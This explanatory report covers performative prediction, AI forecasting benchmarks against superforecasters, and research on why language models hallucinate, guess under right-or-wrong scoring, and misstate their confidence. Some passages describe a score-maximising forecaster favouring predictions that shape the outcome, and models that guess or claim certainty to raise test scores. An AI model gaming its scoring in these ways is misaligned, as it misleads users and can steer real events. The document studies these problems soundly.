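The lamp always does the opposite of what the machine predicts. People react to forecasts less predictably and less completely than the lamp does, which makes a correct forecast easier to find. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, asked whether a forecaster could account for the effect of making a forecast public. In Simon's example, announcing that a candidate will get 60% of the vote might attract people who like to back a winner, or lead the candidate's supporters to stay at home.

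They showed that a correct public forecast still exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. Let f(p) be the share of the vote that the candidate gets when the forecaster announces p. If the forecaster announces 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecaster announces 1, it can't be higher. Somewhere between the two, a smooth curve must pass through a point where

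f(p) = p,

and a forecaster who announces that p will be right.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose a bank's customers get nervous when they hear that others may withdraw their money, so the chance of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.8p when a forecaster announces a probability of p. Announcing 0.2 raises the chance to 0.26, so the forecast is too low. Announcing 0.26 instead raises it to 0.308. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5, the solution of p = 0.1 + 0.8p. It is accurate, but it makes a run five times as likely as announcing 0 would.

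A "yes" or "no" answer doesn't allow such a compromise. If a traffic service predicts that the motorway will be jammed at five o'clock, drivers may avoid it and leave it clear. If the service predicts that it will be clear, they may all take it and cause a jam. The service may still be able to announce a correct probability if drivers change their plans at different levels of risk. But if they all avoid the road when the announced chance of a jam is 50% or more, and all take it otherwise, no announced probability is correct.

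In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that its own predictions have influenced. They call a model stable if this retraining would leave it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error is suitably well behaved. In the bank example, a forecaster who starts at 0.2 and always announces the latest observed chance would move to 0.26, 0.308, 0.346 and so on, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5 at each step.

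A system that tries to get the best score could give a quite different forecast. A common scoring rule penalises a forecast by the squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This normally rewards honesty, but when the forecast affects the event, a forecaster can also improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

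| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast gets the worst score in the table. Announcing 0% and announcing 100% tie for the best score, although one leaves the bank fairly safe and the other nearly always ruins it. Training a system only to minimise this penalty would not favour either announcement over the other.

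*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best-scoring forecast generally isn't self-consistent. For questions with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules bring it as close to self-consistent as one likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this. Another solution is to treat the outcomes as fixed while adjusting the forecast, which removes the reward for influencing them. In the bank example, this leads back to a forecast of 0.5.

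Some situations have several self-consistent forecasts, as with the startup founder whose investors read the prediction. A machine can't use accuracy alone to choose which forecast to announce, so someone has to decide which outcome is better.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

Several AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench asks yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have read the answers. Half of the score comes from "market" questions, which the institute takes from prediction sites and often concern one-off events. The other half comes from "dataset" questions, which a program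 generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics.

The main score is

100 × (1 − √B),

where B is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with an adjustment for how hard the questions were. As Epoch AI explains, a perfect forecaster gets 100% and an uninformed guesser gets 50%. A score of 70% is roughly what someone would get by always giving a 70% chance to whatever then happened.

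In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. By July, a system from Cassi AI was slightly ahead of them on those questions. Superforecasters remained first overall with 69.3, while Lightning Rod, an AI company, reported 67.7 for its fourth-placed model. The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't rule out that Cassi's system, or the best ones from xAI and Google DeepMind, were as accurate overall as the superforecasters, though this doesn't prove they are equal. The institute warns that the results could shift as more questions resolve.

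The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The superforecasters made them in 2024, on different questions, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with current AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving machines with a single past measurement of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but the objection is sound, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and without the teamwork that usually improves their forecasts. Some AI systems may also be relying on human judgment. When the researchers showed GPT-4.5 the current market forecasts, it submitted exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions.

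The forecasting site Metaculus gives people and bots the same questions in the same season, so bots don't have to be compared with old human forecasts. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question, well within the range of luck. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A gap of 0.26 points is like one team giving the right outcome 50.13% when the other gives it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points, which is like 61% against 50%.

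Individual professionals still took the top four places in Wilson's summer ranking, and six of the top ten. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that a bot called laertes was in first place in a separate contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, on 20 August, ahead of two people. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but a year earlier he thought such systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

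An AI that matched superforecasters, who score 69.3, would still fall far short of a perfect 100. Nobody knows how much of that gap comes from chance and how much a better forecaster could close. Progress in AI itself has been especially hard to predict. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. For example, he says, in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem with these forecasts.

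Questions about what would happen if people acted differently are harder to test. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI systems conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. That was about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, and the experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even a correct conditional forecast may not identify a cause, because a weak economy might both decide the election and cause the crash. Finding the effect of the election alone would require replaying history with only the result changed. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

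## Must a language model make facts up?

Some questions have answers that people know but a particular system never learned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In May 2025 the researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

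One explanation for hallucinations like these is statistical and applies to pretraining. Another concerns how developers score models afterwards.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) make the statistical argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider a model straight after pretraining, in ideal conditions where every statement in the training text is true and the world never changes. They look only at arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a person's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule behind it.

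Their main assumption is that the model has generator calibration, meaning it produces statements about as often as they occur in the kind of text it was trained on. More exactly, if a calibrated model produces each statement in a group with the same probability, say one in a million, then the average probability of those statements in real text is also one in a million. Pretraining pushes a model towards this because it rewards good predictions of real text.

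Real text keeps including facts that weren't in the training data, and a simple calculation can estimate how often. Suppose the training data contain 20 birthday notices about nine people. One person appears in five notices, another in four, another in three, two people in two each, and four people in only one. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of people who appear only once by the number of notices. Here that is 4/20, so the next notice has about a 20% chance of being about someone new.

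We can see why this works by removing each notice in turn and checking whether its person appears in the other 19. Only the four one-offs would look new. An estimate from 20 notices is very rough, but with a million independent notices it is almost always within one percentage point of the true value.

If about 20% of future notices will be about new people, about 20% of the notices a calibrated model generates must be statements that were not in its training data. That data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and each new person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these notices will be false.

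In the simplest version of the theorem, with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n,

where M is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once and n is the number of training documents. The miscalibration term measures how far the model is from generator calibration. The next term is negligible for lunches, because the possible combinations of person, dish, place and day vastly outnumber the meals that people actually eat. For birthdays, though, it comes to 300/364, or about 0.8, which makes this version of the bound nearly useless for them.

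The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely, on average, to be true. This assumption fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learned their habits would make fewer things up. Kalai and Vempala prove versions with weaker assumptions, but the error term in one of them grows with the amount of training data. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version guarantees nothing once the number of documents is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements.

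The argument predicts different rates for different kinds of fact. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it reports. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on authors' websites and in other people's references, so a model has no statistical reason to invent them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and one court fined lawyers $5,000 after they cited cases that didn't exist. The theorem explains these errors much less well than it explains invented birthdays. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be to blame, since a neural network is less dependable than a database.

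### Is this output valid?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make a more general argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026). They compare producing true statements with the apparently easier task of recognising them. They imagine a test that involves labelling statements as valid or not, where half are true statements drawn from real text and half are errors drawn at random from all the plausible errors.

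Any language model can take this test. If there are |E| possible errors, label a statement valid when the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 then states that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

- The error rate is the probability that something the model produces is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the model gets wrong.
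- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often real text and the model's own output fall among the statements that the model rates above the cut-off.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but a model that labels it valid produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. Giving true statements too little probability also leads to errors, though less directly. If much of real text falls below the cut-off, a calibrated model's output must fall below it just as often, and nearly everything below the cut-off is false.

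For a person who isn't in the training data, the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore labels every date invalid, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. Since δ is zero here, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

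Pretraining keeps δ small because it adjusts the model to improve its predictions. If the model's output fell above the cut-off more often than real text does, scaling down all the probabilities above the cut-off would improve those predictions. If it fell there less often, scaling them up would.

Kalai and colleagues use the theorem to extend the earlier result to models that answer questions and can abstain. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The percentage counts mentions rather than people. In the example of 20 notices, four of the nine people appear once, but the rate is 4/20. The exact bound subtracts δ, 2/364 and

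(35 + 6 ln N)/√N,

where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, a one-off rate of 20% therefore guarantees an error rate of about 19% when there are a billion examples, but only about 8% when there are a million.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats a birthday that isn't in the training data as if it were drawn at random after training ended. This doesn't change the result, because training reveals nothing about that birthday. By then the model's ratings are fixed, so on average they can't separate the right date from the wrong ones better than chance. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that does about as well as the bound allows by memorising every answer it has seen and guessing at random on the rest.

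Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. People who write about a birthday usually know the date, so they usually give it. A calibrated model gives a date about as often as they do, even though it lacks the information they had.

Some errors come from how a model processes text rather than from a missing fact. When the researchers asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 replied "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but language models process text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

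### Why invention isn't inevitable

These bounds apply to models that keep the calibration they get from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that is not subject to them. It looks up answers in a database, which includes the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never makes anything up. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the research, likewise argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

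The database has very low coverage, though, and it doesn't conflict with the proofs from undecidability, which leave room for a system that abstains.

Theorem 1 implies that a model that never errs on unlearnable facts must have a large δ, so it can't have generator calibration. This does users no harm, because they don't need a chatbot to state strangers' birthdays as often as newspapers do. Generator calibration is also different from confidence calibration.

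A model doesn't always need to be large to abstain well. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to remove hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that some remain because the main tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero, even for a random guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average.

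Nine of the ten popular tests examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" score answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score a 3 or 4, while an otherwise fair response containing hallucinations may score a 5 or 6. Searching for documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a system that finds nothing still scores better by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

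The effect is clear on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on it, and also tried telling the models that only right answers would earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only right answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

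When no rule is stated, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both are told to guess, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, since o4-mini gets 20.2% right. The instruction to guess gives GPT-5-mini 5.8 more right answers per 100 questions, but also 55.9 more wrong ones. GPT-5-mini isn't reliable without the instruction either, because more than half of the answers it gives are wrong.

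### How large should the penalty be?

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p).

This is positive when p(1 + L) > L, so it pays to answer when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L).

The table shows how the two systems from the start of the report score under four penalties. System A got 850 of 1,000 questions right and 150 wrong, while System B got 680 right, 20 wrong and abstained on 300.

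| Penalty L | Threshold t | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 850 | 680 |
| 1 | 50% | 700 | 660 |
| 3 | 75% | 400 | 620 |
| 9 | 90% | −500 | 500 |

With a penalty of 9, A would score higher if it refused to answer every question. An examiner can get the same rankings by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing wrong answers. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns 0, A gets 850 points and B gets 905, so B leads, as it does when L = 3.

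No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They propose open rubrics, which means writing the scoring rule into each question. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't, as students do in exams that announce a penalty. India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues also want the best-known tests to adopt open rubrics, because developers give less attention to separate tests of hallucination.

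### Four models and a consistency check

Researchers tested a simple remedy on four leading models in February 2026 to see which kind of scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows results on SimpleQA without and with the check, in points per 100 questions.

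| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the questions stated no rule, the check reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high accuracy score would leave it out. When the questions stated a rule, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties (0, 1, 3 and 9). Part of this result follows from the design. Abstaining could only lose points at a penalty of zero, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with an instruction to choose the better of the two answers.

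Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions included the rule. At a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, and a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers it gave were right. The models mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

The experiment shows that whether a remedy looks worthwhile can depend on the choice of score. The researchers didn't train any models, so it doesn't show that training on such scores would produce a model that abstains well in ordinary use.

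### How often do current models guess?

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge described earlier, already penalises wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers a model gave divided by the number of questions it didn't get fully right. The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis published the figures for Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and those for Opus and Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

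| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

These differences greatly affect how many wrong answers users get. If two models each answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would give about 18 wrong answers to the other 30, and one with a rate of 4% would give about one.

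According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, so more effort seems to make it guess more.

Such large gaps between leading models suggest that frequent guessing results from how developers train them and is not inevitable in every language model. Models can also guess less without becoming less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

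At least one prominent ranking now gives credit for abstaining. In Artificial Analysis' main index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and a low hallucination rate for another 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. With those weights, System A would earn 8.5 of the 15 available points and System B about 11.5.

### How a model decides whether to answer

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion learned numbers each, on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first word a score. The researchers took the highest score for a word that begins an answer and subtracted the highest score for a word that begins an abstention, such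 as "Unsure". The sign of this margin, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components responsible by attaching a dial to every component and tuning the dials to separate the two kinds of question. They then pushed all the dials up in one run and down in another. Most dials moved as pushed, but those on a median of 5.2% of the components in each model did not. Components that favour answering tend to act early in the model's calculation, while those that favour abstaining tend to act near the end and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

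Strengthening the components that favour abstaining, by up to three times, cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small separate program that based its decisions on the activity of all these components did better. It made the right choice 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did, and wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. So the models' activity contained useful information that they weren't using, as in Wagner's study of false premises.

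The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it can't directly explain the invented birthdays. It also doesn't show that scoring created the pattern. These models declined almost a third of the answerable questions, so they didn't guess whenever they could.

### Does scoring really explain it?

In a separate study, Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reach correct final answers made them abstain less, as the incentive explanation predicts. But nobody has shown how much of the problem comes from public tests. Developers can use one score to train a model and another to advertise it. Three of the four authors who proposed the incentive explanation work or used to work at OpenAI, which chooses how to train its models. Google's Gemini 4 models face the same public tests as GPT-6.2 Astra but guess much less.

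The incentive to guess is also weakest where a guess is least likely to be right. A model that never guessed strangers' birthdays would lose only about one right answer in 365 attempts. A test that doesn't penalize wrong answers gives developers little reason to discourage or encourage these guesses. Habit may explain more in such cases, since a model learns in pretraining that a question about a birthday is usually answered with a date.

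Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a commercial objection in The Conversation in September 2025. He argued that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. He added that estimating a model's uncertainty takes extra computing power, which is hard to justify for a cheap consumer service. The consistency check, for example, needs two answers and a judgment for every question.

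If he is right, better public tests won't be enough, because developers will still want to please customers who prefer a confident reply. The 30% figure may be too pessimistic for everyday use, though. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA's questions, but those are deliberately obscure, and most people ask about more familiar things.

A model that abstains also withholds some correct answers. About 57% of the extra answers that System A gives are right, and they may be worth having for someone who can easily check them, such as a programmer who can run the suggested code. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a system to be, so in most conversations a model that abstains well only when the question states a penalty would still have to judge how much a wrong answer would matter.

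A system that lacks the full answer can still give part of it. If a model's training data showed only that Kalai was born in autumn, the model could answer "in autumn", which would be true and more useful than "I don't know". But a test that accepts only the exact date would score that answer no higher than a wrong date such as 1 January.

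## Can a system know how likely it is to be right?

To abstain at the right times, a model has to estimate its chances of being right. For example, if it knows only that Kalai was born in autumn, it should give any particular autumn date a probability of about 1%. A model that estimated this well would still be wrong sometimes, but users would know how far to trust each answer.

### How to measure calibration

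Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined calibration for weather forecasts. It should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecaster gave a 30% chance, and so on for other percentages. Similarly, if a calibrated system answers 1,000 questions and states its confidence each time, about 30% of the answers it gave with 30% confidence should be right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
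|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 500 | 420 | 84% | 6 points |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 percentage points. Some researchers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The result here is 6.9 points.

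Real systems use many different percentages, so researchers usually group answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and the measured calibration depends partly on the bins they choose. In small samples, stated confidence and accuracy can also differ by chance. A perfectly calibrated system that gives 20 answers at 90% confidence will get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time.

### A score that rewards honesty

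The squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which scored the forecasts of a bank run earlier, is called the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If a system gives its answer a probability p, it scores (1 − p)² when the answer is right and p² when it is wrong, and lower is better. If the true chance of being right is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

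The choice of p doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so the system scores best by stating its true chance of being right. For example, a system with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.21 on average if it says 70%, and 0.30 if it says 100%.

Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and some reasonable-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the plain gap instead of its square, the same system would get an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would do better by exaggerating its confidence.

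The Brier score of a whole set of answers splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration is the average squared gap, which is 0.0048 in the table above. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, which is 70%, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels spread around that 70%, and here it is 0.0208. The total is 0.0048 − 0.0208 + 0.21 = 0.194.

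If the system had reported 70% confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated but scored worse, at 0.21. Its actual confidence levels were slightly miscalibrated, but they helped users tell better answers from worse ones.

An extreme case is a set of yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes". Anyone who gives "yes" a 50% chance every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which questions have that answer. Foster and Hart (2023) give a similar example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 50% every day, and another says 100% and 0% on alternate days and is always right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a score of 0.

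### Can calibration be guaranteed?

Dawid showed that a forecaster who assigns a probability to every possible sequence of weather and updates by Bayes' rule must be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated. He asked whether any such forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could.

Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes a simple way to defeat any fixed forecasting rule. Let it snow on exactly those days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. It then snows on every day with a low forecast and never on the others, so each forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Nobody has to control the weather for this to happen. The rule calculates each forecast from past weather, so anyone who knows the rule can write out the whole disastrous sequence in advance. Oakes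 used a version with chance in it, where a forecast of 20% goes with a real chance of 70%, and a forecast of 80% with a real chance of 20%. (Panigrahy and Sharan's program uses a similar trick against an AI system, by stopping when the system's estimate that it will stop is low.)

Belot also proves that every fixed rule fails on "typical" sequences, though he uses "typical" in a topological sense that doesn't mean failure is probable. A forecaster who always says 50%, for example, is calibrated on nearly all sequences of fair coin tosses. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible sequence, but it gives no estimate of how often a rule would fail on real questions.

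A forecaster can get the guarantee back by choosing forecasts partly at random, as Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration*. In one method, roughly, the forecaster uses only whole percentages and records whether each has been too high or too low so far. A forecast of 0% can't have been too high, and a forecast of 100% can't have been too low. So unless some percentage has been exactly right, there must be two neighbouring ones, say 40% and 41%, where the lower has been too low and the higher too high.

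The forecaster picks one of these two forecasts, 40% or 41%, at random, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error. Rain would worsen the record for 40% and improve the record for 41%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains. Over many days, the average gap shrinks to about a percentage point or less.

This works even if an opponent controls the event, as *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* points out, but the opponent must not see the day's forecast before acting. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) notes that an opponent who sees it first can go back to making the event happen only when the forecast is below 50%.

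The method needs only the record of past forecasts and whether it rained, so a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can become almost perfectly calibrated. Good calibration alone is therefore not evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which measures resolution as well as calibration. They show that a simple procedure can remove a forecaster's calibration error in the long run without losing the expertise in the forecasts.

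### When an average hides a weak subject

Suppose a system gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated overall. But if 800 of the questions are general knowledge and 200 are about tax law, it might get 720 of the first kind right and 80 of the second, in which case only 40% of its tax answers are right, despite its 80% confidence in each.

In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter requirement called multicalibration. The system must be calibrated, to within a set tolerance, on every group of questions in a specified list. The groups may overlap, and could include tax questions, questions in Spanish, and questions with numerical answers.

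Their method searches for a group and a confidence level where the gap is larger than the tolerance, corrects the confidence there, and searches again. Each correction lowers the average Brier score. For example, changing 80% to 40% for the tax questions lowers their score by 0.16. Because a Brier score can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop.

The method needs enough questions with known answers in every group, and it doesn't ensure calibration for a group that nobody listed. The groups also can't get smaller indefinitely. If every question were its own group, calibration would require assigning 100% to each right answer and 0% to each wrong one, which amounts to knowing all the answers.

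### Guarantees based on past questions

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, gives a guarantee even when a model's confidence is badly calibrated. For a multiple-choice test with a 95% target, it could work like this:

1. Collect 999 questions with known answers, and record the probability the model gives to the right answer in each case.
2. Sort these probabilities and find the 50th lowest. Suppose it is 8%.
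3. For each new question, list every option to which the model gives at least 8%.

If the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has at most a 50 in 1,000 chance of ranking below the cut-off, so the list contains the right answer at least 95% of the time. The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but its lists are longer, and a model that only guesses will list nearly every option.

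The 95% is an average over questions, so the lists could contain the right answer 99% of the time in common subjects and much less often in rare ones. A system can also use conformal methods to decide when to abstain, but Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that the guarantee then limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers given. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, it has given wrong answers to only 5% of all the questions, but half of its answers are wrong.

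The argument also depends on new questions resembling the old ones. It fails if users start asking about a new subject, if the facts change, or if someone picks questions to trip the system up. The model's confidence may not reflect these changes.

### What early language models knew about their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the probability a large model gave to an option was close to how often options given that probability were correct, and larger models were better calibrated. For open questions, the researchers had the model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true. The probability it gave to the word "True" was a useful guide to whether the answer was correct, especially when the prompt also included other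 answers the model had produced. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, though the predictions were less well calibrated.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) found that further training could damage calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error rose from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 points after further training. Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, which penalises a model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. When that word is the letter of the right option, the training that produces generator calibration also favours honest confidence. Later training often rewards whole answers that people or automatic graders approve of, which needn't favour honest probabilities. *Which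 Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a recent study in which training on example answers tended to keep models calibrated and training on rewards made them overconfident.

Those measurements used probabilities from inside the model. Most users see only text, so recent studies usually ask the model to state its confidence, and the result depends a good deal on how they ask. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it could describe its confidence in words, in 27% when it could choose to abstain, and in 80% when it had to give a number, nearly always the highest score, 5.

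Models are also consistently more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

### Stated confidence on a very hard exam

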